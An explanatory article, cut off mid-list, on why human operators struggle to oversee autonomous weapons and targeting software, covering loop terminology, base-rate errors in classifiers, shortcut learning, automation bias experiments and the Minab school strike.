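# Limits on human oversight of autonomous weapons and what it would take to overcome them

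## What it means for a person to oversee an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades. Ship-mounted guns such as the American Phalanx detect and shoot down incoming missiles within seconds, and some artillery shells search a patch of ground for engine heat and strike the first target that fits. Newer designs use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from many examples, to search for more kinds of target over larger and more cluttered areas.

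All of these weapons can hit the wrong thing. Governments and campaigners most often propose that a person watch the weapon while it works and stop it when it errs. The commander authorises the weapon's use and sets its task and limits. The operator supervises the weapon during use, or reviews the targets it recommends. This safeguard depends mostly on the operator, who is often badly placed to catch errors and stop them.

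### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

States have not agreed on a legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and a UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The most developed draft is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva under a 1980 arms treaty. It covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The parts need not be in one machine. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), by Article 36, a British NGO that works on the harm weapons cause, gives the example of a drone that gathers images, a computer in another country that processes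 them and a launcher in a third place that fires.

The draft definition covers a weapon that is given only a class of targets and itself determines which objects within that class to attack. The group's chair settled this point at the close of the 2026 session, according to a United Nations transcript. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the draft definition workable and principled, and treated human judgement and control as a separate requirement. That separation is useful because if "autonomous" meant "lacking proper human control", the definition would already answer the question of how well people control autonomous weapons.

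A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions, which a person must accept or reject. The formal difference from an autonomous weapon is that the weapon carries on if the person does nothing, while a recommendation leads to an attack only if someone approves it.

This protects against an operator who has fallen asleep, for instance, but much less against one who is awake and approves everything. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses press investigations into software that the Israeli military reportedly used to list bombing targets in Gaza. One anonymous source said that reviewers often served as a "rubber stamp", and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the person the software had marked was male. Because the source is unnamed and the use of the software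 is alleged, the testimony cannot show how common the practice was, but it does show how a reviewer can give a required approval with almost no judgement.

The technical difference between the two kinds of system can also be small. *Killer Robots* (Article 36, 2013) quotes British military doctrine from 2011, which described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the doctrine, letting the same aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step".

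### An invented example

In this invented example, whose numbers stay the same throughout, a commander sends six loitering munitions to destroy military vehicles. Loitering munitions are armed drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack.

- The munitions search the area for 40 minutes.
- The area holds 1,000 vehicle-sized objects, of which 20 are military.
- Together the munitions nominate about 39 objects, roughly one a minute. A nomination is the system's marking of an object as a target.
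- Each attack lands 15 seconds after the nomination unless the operator aborts it.
- One operator watches all six munitions.

Most real loitering munitions destroy themselves in a single attack. These carry several small charges each, enough to attack everything they nominate.

The 15 seconds are the intervention window, the time between a nomination and the last moment when the operator can stop the attack. Since only 20 of the objects are military, at least 19 of the 39 nominations must be wrong, and nothing on the operator's screen shows which ones. Aborting all 39 attacks would spare every civilian vehicle but make the mission pointless. The operator must therefore judge each nomination in turn, and it is a mistake either to allow an attack on a civilian vehicle or to abort one on a military target.

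Under the GGE's draft, this is an autonomous weapon because the commander supplied a class of targets and the munitions pick the objects. If one setting were changed so that each munition held its fire until the operator pressed "approve", the system would be legally described as decision support, but the operator would still see the same images at the same pace and have to answer the same question about each one.

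### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often classify weapons by where a person stands relative to the "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until that person acts. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks unless the person stops it. With the person out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The operator of the six munitions is on the loop, and the "approve" setting would put that operator in the loop. The phrases spread after Human Rights Watch published a report against "killer robots" in November 2012. According to Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the loop*, that report set off a debate over whether taking people out of the loop is lawful.

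People use the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. The Pentagon's Project Maven finds potential targets in drone footage. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, writes that the person there remains "on the loop" by triggering any lethal action. Someone who must trigger the attack is usually said to be in the loop. The labels are easy to confuse, but if the person does nothing, a weapon with someone in the loop doesn't attack, while one with someone on the loop can.

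The larger weakness of the labels is that they describe a person's position but not what the person can do from it, and more consistent usage would not fix this. Article 36 illustrated the problem in November 2013 with someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop, formally the strongest of the three positions, but has no meaningful control. Similarly, the operator of the six munitions would still be on the loop with 600 munitions to watch, or with only one second to intervene.

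### Oversight, control and when people can act

Human oversight means monitoring a system and being able to notice when it is going wrong and to change or stop what it does. Control is broader, and does not require anyone to steer the weapon by hand. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, lists three ways of exercising control that have emerged from diplomatic talks: limits on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack; limits on where it operates; and interaction between person and machine during use. Oversight is part of the third.

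Control and oversight can each exist with little of the other. An artillery shell that searches for engine heat allows control without oversight. Article 36 describes how a commander positions the search area shortly before launch and then has no say over what the shell strikes inside it. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match the heat signature. If the area is small and the delay short, the commander may well know that no school bus is there, and the arrangement depends entirely on that knowledge. In the reverse case, an operator watches live video from a munition that has stopped receiving commands. Even "oversight" overstates this role, because the operator can see a great deal but change nothing.

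People can act at three stages. Before activation, engineers test the weapon and the commander chooses the target class, area and duration. In the example, these are military vehicles, an area containing 1,000 objects, and 40 minutes, which is long enough for vehicles to enter and leave and make the commander's information out of date. During use, the operator can abort single attacks, or perhaps the whole mission. Afterwards, investigators can work out what the munitions struck. Their findings cannot undo a strike, but they can lead to changed software, changed orders or punishment, which may prevent the next one.

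Much of the work of overseeing an autonomous weapon can be done in advance, when there is time to think. The argument for also keeping an operator is that plans go out of date. Puscas notes that interfaces let operators step in when other forms of control falter or when events have proved the planners' assumptions wrong. The operator is therefore needed most in situations that nobody planned for, which are also where the job is hardest.

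### What a successful intervention needs

Suppose one of the munitions nominates a truck, and the truck belongs to a farmer. The abort succeeds only if four conditions hold together.

The operator needs to know what is under the tarpaulin, who is nearby, and what the software responds to when it marks a truck as military. The operator also has to pay attention to the current nomination without still thinking about the previous one, and weigh the evidence instead of assuming that the machine has already done so. All of this requires enough time to notice, judge and act before the charge lands. The operator also needs the authority and means to stop the attack, including a working abort control, a radio link that reaches the munition, and permission to use them without first asking a superior.

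A person overseeing an autonomous weapon needs both enough information to judge the target and enough time to intervene, and more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. A sharp picture of the farmer's truck doesn't help once the time to intervene has passed, and unlimited time doesn't help someone whose screen shows only a grey rectangle labelled "target".

The main limits on oversight are failures of the first three conditions. An epistemic limit means that the operator doesn't know enough about the system, target or surroundings to judge whether to intervene. A cognitive limit means that the operator has the information but fails to attend to it, weigh it or act on it. A temporal limit means that the operator cannot notice, judge and act before the effect occurs. The fourth condition depends more on engineers and superiors than on the operator's own capacities, but it can also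 fail unnoticed. An abort button is only partly available to an operator whose career would suffer for pressing it. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrides the software may take personal blame if things go badly, whereas one who goes along with it can blame the software.

### Where the three limits come from

Two of the three limits already appear in a lecture given in December 1959 by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener wanted to refute the belief that people must always be able to interfere with a machine they have built. By then, draughts-playing programs had learned to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, granted that people might in principle understand any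 machine sooner or later. The temporal limit is that they may understand it only after it has finished its task, when their criticism comes too late to matter, just as a driver who reacts slowly may already have hit the wall.

Wiener treated a lack of information as a separate problem. He argued that being able to change the machine's course is not enough, because people may not know that they need to. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because the body no longer reports its own position. An operator who has a working abort button but does not know what the munition has found is in much the same state. Wiener also expected learning machines to enter "push-button war" and saw that they would have to learn from war games, whose scoring might not match what a country wants. The article does not discuss operators who have both the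 information and the time but still make the wrong decision.

Half a century later, the NGO Article 36 approached the problem through policy. The British government had promised that weapons would always be under human control, and in *Killer Robots* the NGO set out what that would require. It argued that every individual attack needs "meaningful human control", with adequate information about the target area and about why the system suggested a given object, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the result. Control stops being meaningful, on this account, when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. The six munitions, with 39 nominations in 40 minutes, look very much like that case, unless a lawyer counts the whole mission as one attack. Article 36 (2016) later warned against stretching the word "attack" in this way, and added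 that in equally complex surroundings a larger area and a longer operating time always mean less control.

The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on before its meaning was settled. In diplomacy and ethics, it is now often used to mean that human involvement must be informed and effective, not merely formal. But UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* observed that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over attacks, weapons or certain functions. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, restated the fire-button case and added that pressing the button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not control. Their version includes the operator's state of mind, which earlier versions had mostly treated as a matter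 of supplying information.

Schwarz brought together cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits on human control in a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, and expanded the argument in the 2021 article, which draws heavily on Wiener. The cognitive limit, which is based on psychology, is that people working with computers tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning and trust the machine's answer. The epistemic limit concerns the data a system learned from and the opacity of its calculations, and the temporal limit concerns its speed. Schwarz argues from these limits that such weapons erode people's capacity to act as moral agents, which is a stronger claim than that operators miss mistakes.

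The three limits overlap. Schwarz discusses under the cognitive heading how frequent software updates can keep an operator from forming an accurate picture of how the system behaves, which is at least as much a gap in knowledge. A rough test for sorting such cases is to ask what would happen if the scene froze at the moment of nomination and the operator could study the screen for as long as necessary. If an attentive operator would then get it right, and 15 seconds were too few, the limit was temporal. If the facts were on the screen and the operator had enough time to use them but still approved the attack, the limit was cognitive. If the operator couldn't tell the farmer's truck from a military one even after an hour of careful study, the limit was epistemic.

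## What the operator cannot know

An operator looking at a nomination may not know how the software arrived at it (opacity), what the weapon will do next (unpredictability), whether the weapon's test results hold in this place (changed conditions), or what the object really is (missing ground truth). "Ground truth" is the engineers' term for the facts against which they check a system's output. The phrase "black box" strictly describes only opacity, though people often use it for all four gaps. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements: AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand.

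### Four gaps, one at a time

Each gap can occur without the other three. Opacity, for example, could be the only gap for the crew of a ship whose gun identifies incoming missiles with a neural network, which is software whose behaviour depends on many numerical settings adjusted in training. The crew has tested the gun for years in the waters where the ship now sails. The gun reliably fires at anything fast and inbound, which in those waters is always a missile. Nobody can explain how the network turns a radar echo into a command to fire, but an explanation probably wouldn't change what the crew does.

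A weapon can be unpredictable even when everyone understands how it works. The artillery shell that searches for engine heat strikes the first hot spot it finds of about the right size. Suppose gunners fire one over a depot that holds only enemy tanks, in terrain like that of the trials. They understand the shell, have good reason to trust the trial results and know what is on the ground. They still cannot predict which tank it will hit, because that depends on the wind and on where the shell begins its search. Their ignorance is harmless in this case because every tank in the depot is an acceptable target.

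Now suppose that engineers set the shell's heat threshold in winter trials and an army fires the shell in a desert in July. The rule is as simple as before, and an observer near the target who can see the objects there and measure their temperatures could predict the strike. But sun-heated rocks may now pass the threshold along with engines, so nobody knows whether the hit rate from the winter trials still applies.

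A missile that flies to fixed coordinates is among the easiest weapons to understand and predict, but that doesn't help the operator if the targeting file wrongly describes the building there. Something like this happened in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, when a strike hit a primary school and killed at least 175 people, according to Iranian authorities. Officers at US Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated data, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). The school building had once belonged to a naval base that American forces were attacking. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an American analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. No officer could have found the error by studying the target file, because the file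 itself was wrong.

People chose this target, so this was not an autonomous weapon strike, and accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By September, Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old images, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. Some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the firm Palantir, to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. If this account is right, those staff were wrong about the software as well as the building, because they relied on it for a check it did not perform.

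### Why half of the nominations are wrong

The six munitions in the invented example use a classifier, software that sorts objects into categories. In tests, it flagged 95% of military vehicles as military and wrongly flagged 2% of civilian ones. The search area holds 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones, so on average:

- 95% of 20 gives 19 true nominations.
- 2% of 980 gives 19.6 false nominations.

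Of the 38.6 nominations, 19 are right, which is 49%. Nothing has malfunctioned. Civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces about as many nominations as a high success rate among the military vehicles. Statisticians call the share of military vehicles in the area the base rate. The same classifier, with the same test results, would do far better or worse where the base rate is different:

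| Military vehicles per 1,000 | True nominations | False nominations | Share of nominations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 20 | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |

An operator who knows only the 95% and the 2% cannot tell which row applies. The commander may not know either, because armies rarely have a full count of the vehicles an enemy is trying to hide.

A single accuracy figure is even less helpful. The classifier sorts about 979 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, but software that never nominated anything would also be 98% accurate here. If the munitions still found 19 military vehicles, they could make only one false nomination for 95% of their nominations to be right. The classifier's error rate on civilian vehicles would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

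Even then, the percentage would describe the batch as a whole, and an operator looking at a farmer's truck needs to know whether the system is right about that truck. Amoroso and colleagues write that test statistics cannot predict what a system will do in a single case, and they list this among the basic limits of machine learning. They discuss nuclear early warning, where a rare false alarm from a very accurate detector could lead to an unjustified nuclear strike. People would therefore have to verify its alarms, which could use up the time the software was supposed to save.

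Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each output, but the score may not show how likely that output is to be correct. A score of 90% is useful if about nine in ten of the objects that receive it are labeled correctly. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time with a confidence score of 90%, according to Air Force Times. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program had performed well in perfect conditions and that a subtle change was enough to ruin its results.

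### When test results do not travel

The invented example assumes that the 95% and the 2% hold in the search area. Project Maven's history suggests that this is a large assumption. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. In Bloomberg figures from 2024, relayed by Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, or 30% in snow. Neither account explains how the testers defined success. The figures are better evidence that performance drops sharply when conditions change than of how well Maven performs today.

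Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, ran a controlled version of the same test on radar images, training a network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle standing on sandstone or bare soil. The network named the right type 96.8% of the time on further images from those two scenes, but only 22.8% of the time on images from a factory, a town and woodland. Accuracy also fell as the radar's viewing angle moved away from those used in training. With the amount of training data held constant, it averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Picking one of 40 types is harder than sorting vehicles into military and civilian, so these figures cannot be applied to the munitions, but they show clearly enough that recognition gets worse when the scene or viewing angle differs from the training data.

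A buyer cannot avoid the problem by choosing the system that scores best. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared landmine detectors and found that their ranking changed between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and that larger models did not consistently hold up better than smaller ones. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) scores detectors by how much their outline of a target overlaps with the true outline, where 1 is a perfect match. One detector scored between 0.291 and 0.608 on three common sets of images, but 0.001 on satellite images of tiny ships.

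Operators often lack information about a system because their superiors lack it too. Kuntz (2025) argues that the US Department of Defense lacks tools to predict the accuracy of the algorithms behind its military systems. If the department cannot predict how a classifier will perform in a new region, it cannot tell the operator what to expect there.

### Learning the ground instead of the vehicle

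A different background can matter so much because machine learning systems learn whatever separates the categories in the training examples, which may not be what the engineers had in mind. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and usually illustrate it with two stories. In one, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, though its makers reportedly built it to perform badly. In the other, which may have no traceable source, an army's tank detector had learned to detect cloudy weather because all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days.

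Shaya's experiments are better evidence. One used a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network scored 99.1% on it. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network on the thin border of ground remaining. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Something in the ground differed from one vehicle to the next, though the details of how the military collected the images are not public.

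In unfamiliar scenes, the ground lowered the network's accuracy. When Shaya blanked out everything but the vehicle, accuracy in those scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%. The gain was modest, so most of the fall from 96.8% must have other causes. A second network relied on the ground more heavily than the first, even though it had already learned from about 180,000 radar images. The two scored about the same on complete images, so nobody could have seen this difference in their headline results.

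When the software relies on a shortcut, it responds partly to the field around a vehicle, while the operator looks at the vehicle itself. The operator may well catch a resulting mistake if the video is sharp, but cannot predict which fields will cause a series of them.

### What never enters the data

Shaya also tested the effect of gaps in training images. A network saw 30 types of vehicle from the same angle as the test and 10 types only from an angle 45 degrees away. It recognised those 10 types 9% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images from the test angle. It labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types it had seen from that angle, not as "unknown". In the same way, a weapon's classifier could label an unusual farm truck as a familiar military one.

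In announcing a second report by Holland Michel, this one on data problems in autonomous systems, UNIDIR explained that conflict is too harsh, changeable and adversarial for anyone to collect all the data these systems need. Some of their failures will therefore be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

Other relevant facts are unlikely to become training data. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) discusses "naked soldier" cases, in which an attacker finds an enemy soldier bathing or enjoying the sun. The soldier is a lawful target, and a classifier that flags the soldier as one has made no error. A person might still hesitate, and nobody can list in advance everything that might make a person hesitate.

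Enemies can also cause errors deliberately. A network calculates its output from the numbers that make up an image, so an attacker who has a copy of the network can work out which small changes to the image would shift the output most. This can produce a picture that any person would recognise but the network mislabels. Amoroso and colleagues see such adversarial errors as a reason to keep people involved, because human perception is more robust in these cases. Human involvement does not help much against an inflatable tank, or a civilian lorry with rockets under the tarpaulin, because these can fool people as well.

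Deception can also leave someone with a true belief that is not knowledge. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank aiming at a building. An enemy has tampered with the data feed so that it shows civilians walking past, and by coincidence real civilians are walking past. The soldier has good reason to believe the feed, which has been reliable before, but is right only by luck. Devitt applies a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, under which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The soldier fails this test because the screen would have shown civilians even if the street had been empty.

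The operator of the six munitions often fails the same test. Suppose the only evidence on the screen is the label "military vehicle", and the label is correct. An operator who lets the attack proceed makes the right choice but does not know that the vehicle is military, because the same label appears on about 20 civilian vehicles during the mission.

### Are soldiers black boxes too?

Lindelauf and Meerveld argue in War on the Rocks (2025) that trust in military AI starts with opening the black box. An obvious reply is that soldiers are black boxes too. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) compares the demand for explainable AI with the limits of human deliberation. Armies manage even though commanders can't inspect a soldier's brain before giving an order, and people explain their choices afterwards with reasons that may have had little to do with them.

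The reply is right that people can rely on something without fully understanding how it works, as they do with the ship's gun, but it is a much less convincing defence of the munitions. Commanders have a lifetime's experience of how people go wrong. They know that tired soldiers miss things and frightened ones shoot early, and they can plan for both. Nobody has comparable experience of software that mistakes a patch of ground for part of a tank. A soldier can also tell a commander that he isn't sure what he is seeing, whereas Shaya's network labelled most of what it had not learned as a familiar vehicle. And six copies of one classifier are likely to make the same mistake about the same kind of truck, while six soldiers at six posts will make partly different mistakes.

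Soldiers' superiors therefore have a better idea of when to doubt them, though this does not prove that soldiers are more accurate. An operator needs the same knowledge about a weapon.

### Getting to know a machine

Wood and Rebera accept that much military software will stay opaque and ask how people can use it responsibly anyway. They call a system opaque in practice when a particular user lacks the training to understand it, when it has too many connections for anyone to trace, or when engineers retrain it faster than anyone can review it. They call it opaque in principle when nobody, including its developers, could understand it, for instance because its internal layers have no meaning that people can identify. Software that learns from large datasets is usually opaque in both ways. Explanation displays might help somewhat, but Wood and Rebera put more weight on practical judgement,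 the trained ability to see what a situation calls for without working through a rule.

They think people can apply that ability to the machine itself. They borrow an analogy from earlier work by Wood, a critic of high hopes for explainable AI in the military. A good animal handler reads small cues about what the animal is doing and about to do. An operator could get to know a system in the same way, or as one gets to know a new colleague, and learn the signs that it is near the limit of its abilities.

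The proposal's strict default is not to deploy an opaque system at all. Wood and Rebera argue that judgement is a resource that runs down with use. A commander should hand a task to an opaque system only when she expects that her own judgement would otherwise run out, and only after looking for a more predictable system or a subordinate who could take it on. They imagine a meter of her remaining judgement that runs from 100 to 0. If she has delegated tasks and ends the day well above zero, she delegated too much. Someone who lacks even a minimal understanding of how a system works and what mistakes it might make should not use it, and someone who understands a little should use it only in a small area and for a short time.

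The default is the best part of this, because it makes those who want to use the weapon show why they need it. The idea of acquaintance is shakier. Wood and Rebera argue from philosophy and military practice, and they report no trials of whether operators can develop such a feel for a classifier. A dog handler learns by seeing whether the dog was right, but the munitions' operator seldom sees whether the classifier was. It may be impossible to tell from a burnt-out wreck whose truck it was, and after an abort the munition flies on and nobody checks. If retraining can outpace formal review, it can also outpace acquaintance, and after an update the operator may in effect be working with a different classifier. The scheme also needs commanders to use judgement to notice in time that their judgement is running low.

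### Can a track record replace understanding?

A track record is a more formal way of getting to know a system. Most airline passengers cannot explain a jet engine, but they board because planes very rarely crash. This attitude fits reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Devitt includes reliabilism among the frameworks for evaluating autonomous weapons.

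Suppose an army wants to show that the classifier wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of civilian vehicles, the rate at which about 95% of the nominations in the example would be right. By a standard rule of statistics, *n* trials without an error give 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, so the army would need a record of roughly 3,000 civilian vehicles in a row without a false nomination. That number is manageable, but it is harder to ensure that all 3,000 resemble the vehicles and surroundings of the next mission, that nobody changes the software in the meantime, and that someone finds out what each vehicle really was.

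A track record can substitute for understanding a system within the conditions that produced the record, but it does not show where those conditions end. Finding that out takes some understanding of the system. Networks scored about 99% on the military radar images, but the score did not show how much of it the ground alone could produce. Researchers discovered this by hiding the vehicle or its surroundings to see what changed. They did not need to trace every calculation inside the network, but they did need some understanding of what it was responding to.

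The record is more useful when broken down by conditions. Shaya suggests comparing the angle of each radar image with the nearest angle in the training library for each type of vehicle, and passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large. The system already has the angle, so this check doesn't require understanding how the network works, but someone first had to discover that the angle mattered.

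Even a good record of the munitions' performance is more useful to the commander than to the operator. The commander decides whether to launch at all, and an error rate helps with that decision. A commander who expects 19 true nominations and about 20 false ones might refuse, or choose an area with fewer civilian vehicles. The operator has to decide about one truck. The operator could learn from a complete record for this area that about half of the nominations are wrong, but would need other evidence to find out whether this truck is one of the wrong ones, such as data from a second sensor or a report from someone on the ground who can look under the tarpaulin.

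## How attention and trust fail when people check a machine

Suppose the operator of the six munitions gets the better evidence, an image from a second sensor showing hay bales under the farmer's tarpaulin. The image appears on the screen beside the label "military vehicle". The operator may still let the attack go ahead, either without looking at the image or after looking at it and deciding that the software is probably right. Researchers first studied such failures in aviation, and later in hospitals. Work on military tasks is more recent, and there is much less of it.

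### Too much trust, too little attention, too little trust

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the standard names for these two errors, commission and omission. An operator who lets a munition hit the hay truck because of the label makes an error of commission, since operators accept this weapon's advice by doing nothing. An error of omission could happen if a munition correctly nominates an army truck and a bus then pulls up beside it. The software only sorts vehicles into military and civilian, so it gives no warning about the bus, and the operator, who has come to rely on warnings, doesn't notice it.

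Complacency means checking a machine less often or less carefully because it has worked well so far. An operator who stops watching the video after ten good nominations is complacent, even if the next ten are good too, and will approve the first bad one. Automation bias does not require complacency. Someone can study the truck closely, conclude that it belongs to a farmer, and still defer to the label.

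Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Even an operator who distrusts the software can lose it, for example by watching one munition so closely that they don't see another drifting towards a village. Loss of skill is slower, so short experiments cannot detect it. Someone who spends two years approving the software's labels may get worse at telling vehicles apart unaided, and so become less able to recognise a wrong label.

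Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. After watching two farm trucks burn, the operator might abort every remaining attack, including those on military vehicles. Kahn and colleagues argue that aversion can do as much harm as bias. They suggest that it gets less attention partly because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same.

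### Why a better machine is harder to check

How much the operator should trust a nomination depends on how often the classifier is wrong and how well the operator can identify targets without it. Suppose the operator, using only the video, can tell a military vehicle from a civilian one 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the classifier's.

The munitions make 19 true nominations and 19.6 false ones. About 3.8 of the true nominations and 15.7 of the false ones will look civilian to the operator. So when the operator sees a civilian vehicle where the label says military, the operator is right about four times in five. An operator who always acts on that doubt cuts the number of civilian vehicles hit from about 20 to about 4, but also mistakenly spares about 4 military vehicles.

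If engineers reduce the classifier's error rate on civilian vehicles from 2% to 0.1%, the munitions still make 19 true nominations but only about one false one. On average, 3.8 of the true nominations still look civilian to the operator, along with 0.8 false ones. When a nominated target looks civilian, the classifier is therefore now right about five times in six. An operator who knows these numbers should ignore the doubt, and will then let the one false nomination through.

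An operator who trusts the classifier over their own eyes is therefore not always biased. On these numbers, the better classifier is also much safer, since it hits one civilian vehicle without any help, while the worse one hits four even with a careful operator. But the better classifier's operator contributes almost nothing. That matters if snow or an unfamiliar region sharply raises the error rate, because the operator's trust was reasonable only at the old rate and the screen doesn't show that the rate has changed.

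Real operators also get out of the habit of checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is likely because people get less practice at catching errors when errors are rare. The original classifier makes a false nomination about every two minutes, which is unpleasant but keeps the operator alert. The improved one makes only one in the whole 40-minute mission, somewhere among 19 good ones.

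Kahn and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to human factors and training, which seems only partly right. Training might keep an operator attentive, but if the operator's doubts are correct one time in six, they are still not worth acting on. To catch the rare error, the operator would need better evidence than the video provides.

### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people abandon their own judgement when a machine disagrees. In the first experiment, 135 university students took part in a simulated drone mission of 12 rounds. To make them take it seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. In each round, a student saw eight grey aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as "enemy" and half as "civilian".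 One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the student had to recall which it had been. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, and the student chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot disagreed with students at random in half of the rounds, so its opinions gave them no information about whether they were right. Its script described it as fallible and left the final decision to the student. When it disagreed, students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. When it agreed, they kept their answer in 98.8% of cases and became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

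The second experiment took place online, with 423 American adults. They reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Accuracy fell below chance because an adviser that disagrees at random with someone who is right 65% of the time will be wrong in about 65% of the disagreements. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of the time for a humanlike robot and 65.1% for a plain machine that gave its opinions in a text box.

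Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to real military target identification and was not especially stressful. The participants had no relevant training. They never learned whether they had been right, so they could not easily discover that the robot was guessing. On average, the online participants rated the robot's ability as 3.8 out of 5 and their own as 2.9. Following the robot was defensible given what they knew, and was "overtrust" from the point of view of someone who knew it was guessing.

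The experiments also differ from the munitions case because the mark was no longer in the photograph, while the farmer's truck is still on the operator's screen. Studying the photograph for an hour would not have recovered the answer, so by the frozen-scene test the experiments partly measured a lack of knowledge. But the munitions' operator lacks feedback, as the participants did.

The percentages can't be applied directly to the munitions, but they help to show how much harm deference on this scale would do. With the original classifier, an operator who identified vehicles correctly by eye 80% of the time and always acted on doubt would let about 4 civilian vehicles be hit. If the same operator deferred to the label in 58.3% of disagreements, about 13 would be hit. The true figure might be lower, because Holbrook's participants kept to their own judgment more often when it was right and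 when they had first identified the target as civilian.

### Does fast thinking explain it?

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, written for diplomats, Noel Sharkey draws on psychology to distinguish two kinds of reasoning. Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants limits on autonomous weapons. Automatic reasoning is quick and nearly effortless, as in riding a bicycle. Deliberative reasoning is slow, uses up attention and memory, and breaks down easily under stress or haste. Automatic reasoning starts first, and a person can override it if conditions allow.

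Sharkey lists four properties of automatic reasoning that make it dangerous for someone supervising a weapon. Supervisors who reason this way suppress doubt, so they treat an ambiguous object as a definite target. They invent causes and intentions, for example by mistaking people loading rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles. They favour whatever a computer suggests, and Sharkey places automation bias under this property. They also ignore missing evidence, so they mistake a man firing a rifle for a fighter when they have not seen the wolf hunting his goats.

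From this, Sharkey draws up five levels of control:

1. A person examines the target with full awareness of the situation and time to deliberate.
2. Software suggests several targets, and a person chooses.
3. Software selects one target, and a person must approve the attack.
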